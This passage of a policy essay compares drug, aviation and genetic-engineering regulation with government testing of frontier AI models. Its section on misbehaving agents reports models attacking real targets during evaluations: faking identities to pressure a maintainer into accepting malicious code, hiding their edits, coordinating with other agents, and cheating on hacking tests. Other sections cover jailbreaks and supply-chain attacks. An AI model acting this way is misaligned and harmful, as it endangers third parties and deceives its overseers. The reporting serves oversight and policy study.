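Foreign regulators have kept mutual recognition and still rely on the FAA for much of their work on American aircraft, but they examine the riskiest features more closely. They could do this because they had retained their own legal powers and engineers. A country that relied entirely on an American AI testing body would have no such fallback if that body missed something or lost its independence.

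### What regulators relied on, and what AI lacks

Drug and aircraft regulators can use one another's work partly because they agree on what test results mean. An airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability. AI testers have few such measures. Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Tests can also miss dangers nobody has thought of.

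Drug testing was crude in 1938, and it improved partly because the law gave companies a reason to do it well. Regulation and trial methods developed together over most of a century. AI testers may not have that long, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that trial and error is a poor strategy if the first serious error could be catastrophic.

Regulators also need to see the evidence. A drug company has to notify the FDA before it starts human trials, so it can't easily hide a bad result by never mentioning the trial. It also has a strong reason to keep the officials' trust, because it expects to bring them more drugs. Frontier labs release models often and would have the same incentive, but only if a regulator could delay their next release. Regulators tend to have less access to evidence after approval. Five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their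 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

Liability gives companies another reason to look for faults that official tests might miss. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and most of the money went to airlines and victims' families. Lawsuits may be a less reliable check on medicines. Seidman thought American patients had difficulty suing the makers of prescription drugs. Courts have barely begun to decide who is responsible when a customer modifies an AI model and someone else misuses it.

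A pill has the same chemical formula wherever a patient takes it, but developers and customers keep changing AI models after release. They can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. Aviation offers a partial solution, since regulators must approve significant changes to a certified design. But someone has to judge which changes are significant, and the manufacturer knows most about them, a weakness that the Boeing 737 MAX exposed.

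Regulators can ground a fleet of aircraft, and in 1962 the FDA ran a nationwide campaign to recover thalidomide tablets. An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to withdraw than an aircraft or a drug, but no one can recall every copy of a stolen or open-weight model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should sometimes come before a large training run. They also think common minimum rules across countries matter far more for AI than for medicines, since an unsafe drug mostly harms people in the countries where companies sell it.

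## Safety rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s

Safety rules for genetic engineering spread much faster than drug laws had, although no disaster had prompted them and no treaty required them. By July 1979, three years after the United States issued its rules, 28 countries had written their own or were using another country's, according to lists that the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, published in 1981. Britain, by comparison, took between nine and 33 years to match the main American drug laws.

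The rules covered recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies and may make whatever the added genes code for, such as a human protein.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 several biologists became worried about a plan by Paul Berg of Stanford University to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can make human cells behave like tumour cells. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 researchers at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards of the new genetic engineering methods, and the academy asked Berg for help.

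In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and any that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Berg's group also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider drawing up guidelines.

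Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But Russell (1984) reports in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* that participants at a meeting in Oxford a year after the letter conceded that some scientists had already begun work.

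In February 1975, about 150 people, including 52 scientists from 15 foreign countries, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated danger, but that a few experiments should still wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

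An international agreement of a sort therefore came before any national rules. It took only seven months because the participants were scientists who could commit only themselves. Governments and funding bodies then had to turn it into rules, which they did country by country.

### The American guidelines

An NIH committee wrote the American rules. After 48 biologists complained that a draft was weaker than the Asilomar recommendations, the committee tightened it. The final version, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976, was stricter than those recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the government's Federal Register.

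The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 required little more than good laboratory practice and trained staff. A P4 laboratory needed airlocks, a shower room and equipment to decontaminate all the air that left it, and scientists had to handle the organisms inside sealed cabinets. The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment according to its estimated risk.

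NIH prohibited six kinds of experiment unless it granted an exception. Scientists could not, for example, clone genes for certain toxins, give drug resistance to microbes that cause disease, or release an organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. They also could not grow more than 10 litres of a culture unless they had shown that its new DNA was harmless.

Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to review its projects. If a scientist broke the rules, NIH could stop funding that project or all such projects at the institution. A university that took any NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all its work in the field, whoever paid for it. This gave NIH a good deal of power over universities without any new law.

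Outside reviewers sometimes caught things an applicant had missed. One applicant did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison. A member of the NIH committee happened to know the species, and the committee rejected the proposal.

### Britain's advisory group

Britain announced an inquiry under Lord Ashby a week after Berg's letter appeared in Nature. Officials were already worried about laboratory safety, because in 1973 a technician had caught smallpox at a London laboratory and two people visiting the patient in the next hospital bed had died. In January 1975, after five months, Ashby's group recommended that the work continue with precautions. Russell criticises the report for listing risks and benefits without explaining how to compare them. Ashby's group also raised the possibility of germ weapons but declined to discuss it.

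A second group, under Sir Robert Williams, wrote a code of practice in 1976 and recommended a permanent Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. In November that year, a minister told Parliament that the advisory group would examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and advise on precautions (Hansard (1976)).

The American guidelines sorted experiments into categories in advance, while the British group judged each proposal separately. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, likened the British method to common law (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The British also relied more on secure laboratories and less on weakened bacteria. From August 1978, regulations under an existing workplace safety law required scientists in companies as well as universities to notify the group of their proposals.

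### How other countries adopted the rules

Eight of the 28 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, drafted their own rules. Another 19 adapted rules from abroad. Sixteen of those drew at least partly on the American guidelines and five on the British ones. Israel, the remaining country, mostly followed the American rules. Russell found that many governments had waited for the American and British assessments. This was sensible for a country such as Poland, which had only three laboratories in the field.

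European scientific bodies helped governments choose between the British and American rules. The European Molecular Biology Organisation, an association of scientists, set up an advisory committee in 1976 that compared the two systems and warned against mixing them. The European Science Foundation, whose members were research councils and academies, feared that countries that mixed the two might pick the more lenient parts of each. In October 1976 it recommended the British approach. Its members controlled much of the research money in their countries, so they could act on the advice, but several still preferred the American rules. Sweden had planned to use the British code, but by 1980 it was using the American guidelines, which had become less strict, under a British-style committee.

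In November 1977 a committee of American federal agencies concluded that international control didn't need a treaty. The European Commission wanted something more binding than countries copying rules voluntarily, and in December 1978 it proposed a directive that would have required prior authorisation for all but low-risk work. Britain, France and Denmark were among its critics. By the time the governments finished discussing it, most experts thought the risks were smaller than first thought, and the Commission settled for a non-binding recommendation to register the work.

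Some research moved abroad because countries had different rules. The Dutch government was so cautious that for a time Dutch scientists did nearly all their genetic engineering in foreign laboratories or with DNA that others had prepared abroad. The American ban on cloning the hepatitis B virus gave two European groups a head start of about a year. The Office of Technology Assessment had little other evidence that the guidelines had hurt American companies, though some drug companies had to wait while they built safer laboratories.

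### Private companies and local bans

The American guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money. Three weeks before they came out, Fredrickson met about 30 representatives of industry, who were reluctant to promise compliance because they wanted to protect trade secrets. In March 1977 the committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could cover all the research. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter ones, and new evidence was making the research look safer.

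NIH's advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to make the guidelines compulsory for institutions without NIH funding. The health secretary decided against it, and NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme instead. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because she and her colleagues seemed to be approving industrial projects without any authority over them. The standards authority that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are planning could have the same problem.

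*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most companies complied. They had reason to, because a court might have treated a breach of the guidelines as negligence, and Congress could have returned to the subject. The Office of Technology Assessment was less confident about newer companies, which hadn't been operating when a law seemed inevitable.

Some cities considered acting on their own. In July 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. A panel of residents questioned scientists on both sides for several months and recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The council made these safeguards local law in February 1977. Fredrickson regarded the prospect of different rules in every city as one of the most serious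 threats of the period, but the Cambridge law also covered private laboratories, closing a gap that Congress had left open.

### Who set the agenda

Critics complained that scientists had reduced a large question to one of laboratory safety. The organisers of Asilomar chose to focus on scientific issues and leave ethical ones aside. The NIH committee had only one member from outside science when it drafted the guidelines, and its task didn't include asking whether the research should happen at all. NIH said it was addressing the safety of the research, not the possible future use of the methods to alter human beings. NIH was also an awkward regulator, because its main job was to promote the research.

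Focusing on accidents first can reasonably be defended. Scientists were already doing the experiments, so accidents were the most urgent concern, and a committee that had to settle the ethics of altering human genes first might never have produced any rules. But the wider questions got little attention later either. France set up a separate ethics committee, but it met only when the technical committee referred a case to it, which seldom happened. In 1978 the American health secretary added experts in law, ethics and public policy to the NIH committee and required a fifth of each local committee's members to come from outside the institution. The NIH committee still dealt mostly with technical matters.

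AI companies that write their own tests could narrow the agenda in a similar way. They might measure the dangers that are easiest to test for and leave out questions such as how fast anyone should build more capable systems.

### How the rules were relaxed

Three pieces of evidence in 1977 changed many scientists' minds. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama concluded from experiments that the weakened bacterium most laboratories used posed no danger to people. Infectious disease experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, found no support for the feared hazards. Other experiments suggested that simple and complex organisms exchange genes in nature, so the laboratory method was less novel than it had seemed.

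Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months of their release. The NIH committee started work in January 1977, but the revision took two years, partly because the original text had no procedure for changing it. In January 1979, the new version took effect. It exempted some experiments, lowered the containment level for almost all the others and included a procedure for further changes. By the end of 1980, scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest levels, and about 97% needed no federal registration or review.

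NIH based the first big relaxation of its rules more on expert judgement than on direct tests of the risk. In 1977, researchers proposed a European test in which they would put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and give the bacteria to as many as 1,000 mice. They didn't finish it until 1980. The experts' judgement has held up well. By 1984, the British government described the hazards as real but smaller than people had feared (Hansard's *genetic manipulation advisory group*).

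Other countries copied the relaxation too. By 1980, Australia had loosened its rules in line with the American and British changes. This did little harm because the evidence supported looser rules, but a country that follows another's rules may also follow when that country relaxes them for bad reasons.

### Why copying was quick, and what AI lacks

The research community was small and its members knew one another. By Russell's figures, in 1980 the United States had 50 laboratories in the field, Britain had 45, Japan had 35, and no other country had more than 20. John Tooze was secretary of both the European Molecular Biology Organisation and a worldwide committee on genetic experiments, and also sat on the European Science Foundation's committee. Frontier AI has even fewer developers, but they are commercial rivals who keep much of their work secret, whereas most of the biologists worked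 in universities and published their results.

Public money made the rules easy to enforce. Sixteen of the 28 countries could enforce them by controlling research grants, and only Hungary and the Soviet Union had made theirs legally binding. Frontier AI companies don't depend on government grants, so governments can't enforce rules on them this way. Governments could instead make access to their markets conditional on following the rules, but that would generally require legislation, and the American attempt to legislate on recombinant DNA failed.

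There was also little money at stake at first. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. By the time companies had much to lose, the rules were in place and being relaxed. AI developers, by contrast, already earn most of their income from the models that governments would be testing.

Governments also had a strong domestic reason to copy the rules, since an escaped organism would probably have harmed people in or near the laboratory first. A country that tests its own AI models gets less protection, because an attacker can use a model from anywhere.

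The biologists' rules became easier to follow as the estimated risk fell. If AI models become more dangerous, the tests will have to become stricter each year, and a country that copied the first version may not want to copy the next.

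## Government testing of AI models in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States had no research grants to withhold from AI companies, so they had to ask for access to the companies' models. The leading developers mostly agreed. Relying on voluntary access let both governments start testing quickly, but a developer can refuse, and a new administration can give the testers a different job.

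### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on large AI models, with initial funding of £100 million, and in June it put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, during the Bletchley summit. By February 2024 it had hired 23 more researchers and started testing models before release, according to a progress report on AISI's *Blog*. Getting from the announcement to working tests took about ten months and didn't require Parliament to pass a law.

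The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to AISI's *About* page. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in its October 2026 budget. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million a year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the National Security Agency (NSA) and other parts of the American government also evaluate models.

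A Conservative government created the institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave aside bias and freedom of speech, according to DSIT's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work wouldn't change. Its later publications largely support his claim, since they still include research on whether models deceive their testers or could escape human control.

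### What the British tests have found

The AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years, including OpenAI's o1 and several of Anthropic's Claude models (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). It pooled the results in a report in December 2025. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about half by 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

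Those figures went out of date within months. In April 2026 the institute found that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. CAISI (2026) reported that by July the two most reliable models were succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. But the simulated network has no staff defending it, so these results don't show that a model could break into a well-run company.

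The institute also looks for jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safety rules, and has found one for every system it has tested. However, the time its testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. It is hard to know how much credit the institute deserves, since developers were strengthening their safeguards anyway. It did find dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, according to Beaumont, and it works with developers to fix the problems it finds.

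Foreign governments can read the institute's published results and use Inspect, its testing software, which has been free since April 2024. Britain could publish the results and release the software without waiting for an international agreement.

### Testing by consent

From the beginning, the institute has had trouble getting models. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the promises at Bletchley (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the government to name the companies that had refused. In January 2026 an opposition question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models early. The minister, Narayan, replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on such matters (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company therefore risks little by refusing, because the public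 may never hear of it.

The institute seemed to have good access to unreleased models in the first half of 2026. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, though the MPs' findings of 2024 suggest otherwise.

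Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House made the request.

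On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, and Google was not among the companies the White House had reportedly asked, so the announcement doesn't show that the institute received Mythos 5.1. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

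This episode is evidence that national testing doesn't naturally lead to cooperation. The United States used its own review as a reason to make an ally's testers wait, although the ally had more experience. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The known delay lasted weeks, which does little harm if it doesn't happen again.

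Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that the institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law would help with models on sale in Britain, but it might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations.

The institute also has no power over what happens after a test. It examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September. On 28 September, after the release, it published a finding that the model made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Even if the institute had known about this behaviour before the release, it could only have advised OpenAI to wait.

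### How other countries followed

The United States announced its own institute within days of Britain's, and other governments soon did the same.

| Government | Body | Founded or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | November 2023 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | November 2023 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 |
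| European Union | AI Office | First half of 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 |
| India | AI Safety Institute | January 2025 |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI | January 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 |

Seven governments besides the first two had acted within 15 months. This was far faster than drug laws spread and about as fast as the genetic engineering rules did. The bodies differ a good deal in size and purpose, and the EU's AI Office is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise. Most of these governments copied an office with technical staff, and Britain and the United States had no mandatory test to copy.

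International meetings also helped the institutes spread. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU said they would work together on the science of AI safety through institutes of this kind. Britain could show its institute to other governments at a series of summits, so it would be hard to separate the effect of its example from the effect of the meetings.

In November 2024 officials met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including Kenya, which had no institute. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

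The network's members have run joint tests since the launch. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. An exercise published in July 2025 covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and Britain led the cybersecurity work. The participants said they cared more about understanding the problems of testing agents than about how any particular model scored. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practice.

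### Whether governments rely on one another's tests

Britain and the United States have cooperated on testing AI models more than any other countries. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the full version of o1 before release, and published their results in November and December 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

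There is no public example of a government accepting another government's test result in place of its own. The White House wanted an American review even of models that British experts were ready to test. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent months negotiating to get Mythos 5 and began its own tests in September, according to TNW, although the British institute had seen the model before its release. Governments also have little to recognise yet, because AI test results in Britain and the United States do not lead to approvals. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept one another's work because an approval has legal consequences and a second full review would be expensive.

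Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. The British and American governments published their assessment of the model on 23 July. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, but it completed a 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to break into computers. The governments had a useful result before an irreversible release, but neither had a procedure for acting on it.

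### The American institute under two presidents

President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 requiring the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety test results. The department set up its institute soon afterwards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, ending the reporting requirement but leaving the institute in place. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and observers expected it to promote AI more than restrain it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It continued to test models, including those of China's DeepSeek. In 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job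 after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

The binding reporting requirement in the American system disappeared in a day, while voluntary testing lasted. Testing may have lasted simply because it was useful to an administration worried about hackers and China, and because companies had to do only what they had agreed to. Congress could have protected the reporting requirement by putting it into law, since a president can't repeal a statute.

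On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. Experts from other agencies also take part in the testing, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. This gives the government a good view of the leading models, but the public sees much less because CAISI hasn't published most of the evaluations.

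### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, directing officials to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

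The order addresses only one of the dangers that Hassabis and Amodei want tests for, leaving out biological weapons and loss of control. An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House pulled the order in May over fears that it would hold back the industry, and the final version cut the limit to 30 days. Six weeks later Hassabis proposed the same limit.

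The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so the order can't be the basis for a compulsory testing regime. It doesn't prevent Congress from creating one or change the government's other powers. The framework may not be entirely voluntary in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts.

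### The interventions of the summer

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could jailbreak the models, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. On 26 June more than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos. The government lifted the restrictions four days later, but organisations outside the United States still couldn't use Mythos.

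The order to Anthropic came after Amazon reportedly raised concerns about Mythos with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. It didn't come from a testing programme. British testers had examined both models before release, and the American government had an agreement with Anthropic to do the same. Either the earlier tests missed the problem or their results didn't reach anyone who would act on them. In both cases, the lack of a rule connecting tests to a decision was a bigger problem than a shortage of tests.

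OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. No law required either company to do this, but both had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, which gave them a good reason to cooperate and seems to have influenced them. In that sense, the United States already had something stronger than a voluntary system, though less predictable than a law would be.

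### A secret framework

On 4 August companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review a draft of the framework. The White House decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country couldn't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the text. The 28 organisations that signed it ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

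Secrecy also makes it harder for other countries to follow the American example. A foreign government can download and try Britain's testing software, but it can't adopt a benchmark that the NSA has classified or judge whether the threshold is sensible. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the rest of the framework, such as which models qualify and what happens after a bad result. If the United States wants its tests to become the basis for international ones, it will have to publish at least that much.

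### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory promised four layers of protection:

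- Controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- A committee of the company's board that oversees the rest.

The accord covers more risks than the June order, including biological and chemical threats, and it applies during training as well as before release. But it gives the government no role. The companies choose their own auditors and have no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord probably won wide support because it required little. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen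 Huang signed it, though they had opposed the order that would have created a standards body under federal supervision.

On 3 December officials and the companies set the first deadlines, according to CNA (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The companies face no penalty for missing these deadlines, but the dates make it possible to check whether they have kept their promises, which was hard under the accord alone.

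A task force of senior officials is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. The accord says that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Biden obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023, and three years later they have not led to any federal law.

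### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing more than once. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to stop developers from deploying an advanced model unless they had taken part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was considering in October 2026, would require internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation.

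Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published a plan on 7 October. Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would write standards for models that could cause a catastrophe, and independent auditors would check that a developer met them before release. The plan also calls for working with allies on common standards and setting up a hotline with China for emergencies. MeriTalk reported that senators left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package.

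No American bill for mandatory testing had become law by late November. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its new session in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Britain hasn't made testing mandatory either. In July 2025 a minister answered a question about mandatory testing by promising AI legislation (Clark 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*), but the government now wants international principles first. Three years of voluntary testing isn't unusually long, since Britain reviewed medicines on a voluntary basis for eight. But American legislators could have acted without waiting for any other country, so the lack of an international agreement can't explain why they haven't.

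### When agents misbehaved during tests

On 28 July 2026 the British institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute had been running seven models through simulated networks to measure their hacking abilities. Agents had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by a version of GPT-5.6.

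In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but said only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

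The testers had made some of this possible by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as evaluators commonly did, to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute isn't sure whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

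Testing can itself be dangerous. The institute had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with weaker models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. The agents began misbehaving on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody was watching the tests as they ran. If a large and experienced institute can make this mistake, a new one with a dozen staff could easily make a worse one. That is a good argument for sharing security methods between countries, but a weaker one for delay, because developers will go on testing their own models whatever governments do. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July, and Anthropic has reported four cases of its own.

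The scores are also less reliable than they look. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. It has also found that an agent can solve harder tasks if testers let it use more computing power, so its score depends partly on how much they allow. Hassabis and the June order both rely on benchmark thresholds, which need a fixed rule for how much computing power a model may use during testing. Otherwise, two countries using the same benchmark but different amounts of computing power could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

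Still, the test revealed a kind of deception that the institute had never seen so clearly outside a laboratory exercise. The institute published the details within weeks, so other evaluators could learn from them.

The incidents also show that a test in the last 30 days before release comes too late to prevent harm a model does while its developer is still training or evaluating it. Rules to prevent such harm would have to cover how a company isolates and monitors its models on its own premises. A foreign government has little chance of inspecting those premises, but the government of the country where the developer works can require access by law. Most of the leading models are developed in the United States.

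## AI safety laws in the European Union and American states

The federal government has not used that power, but the European Union and three American states have passed binding laws on frontier models. These laws require developers to assess their own models' risks and disclose some of what they find, but none makes developers pass a government test before release. Other governments have already copied parts of these laws, mostly the mildest parts.

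### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, apply to models trained with at least 10^23 operations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. At 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, can apply the upper level to a smaller model that poses similar risks.

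The EU's upper threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. On those estimates, the EU's stricter duties covered about six times as many models as the American threshold did. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American threshold.

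The Act describes the stricter duties only in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, supplies the detail. Developers that sign the code agree to outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. Signatories have between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta refused and that Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. Both companies must still obey the Act.

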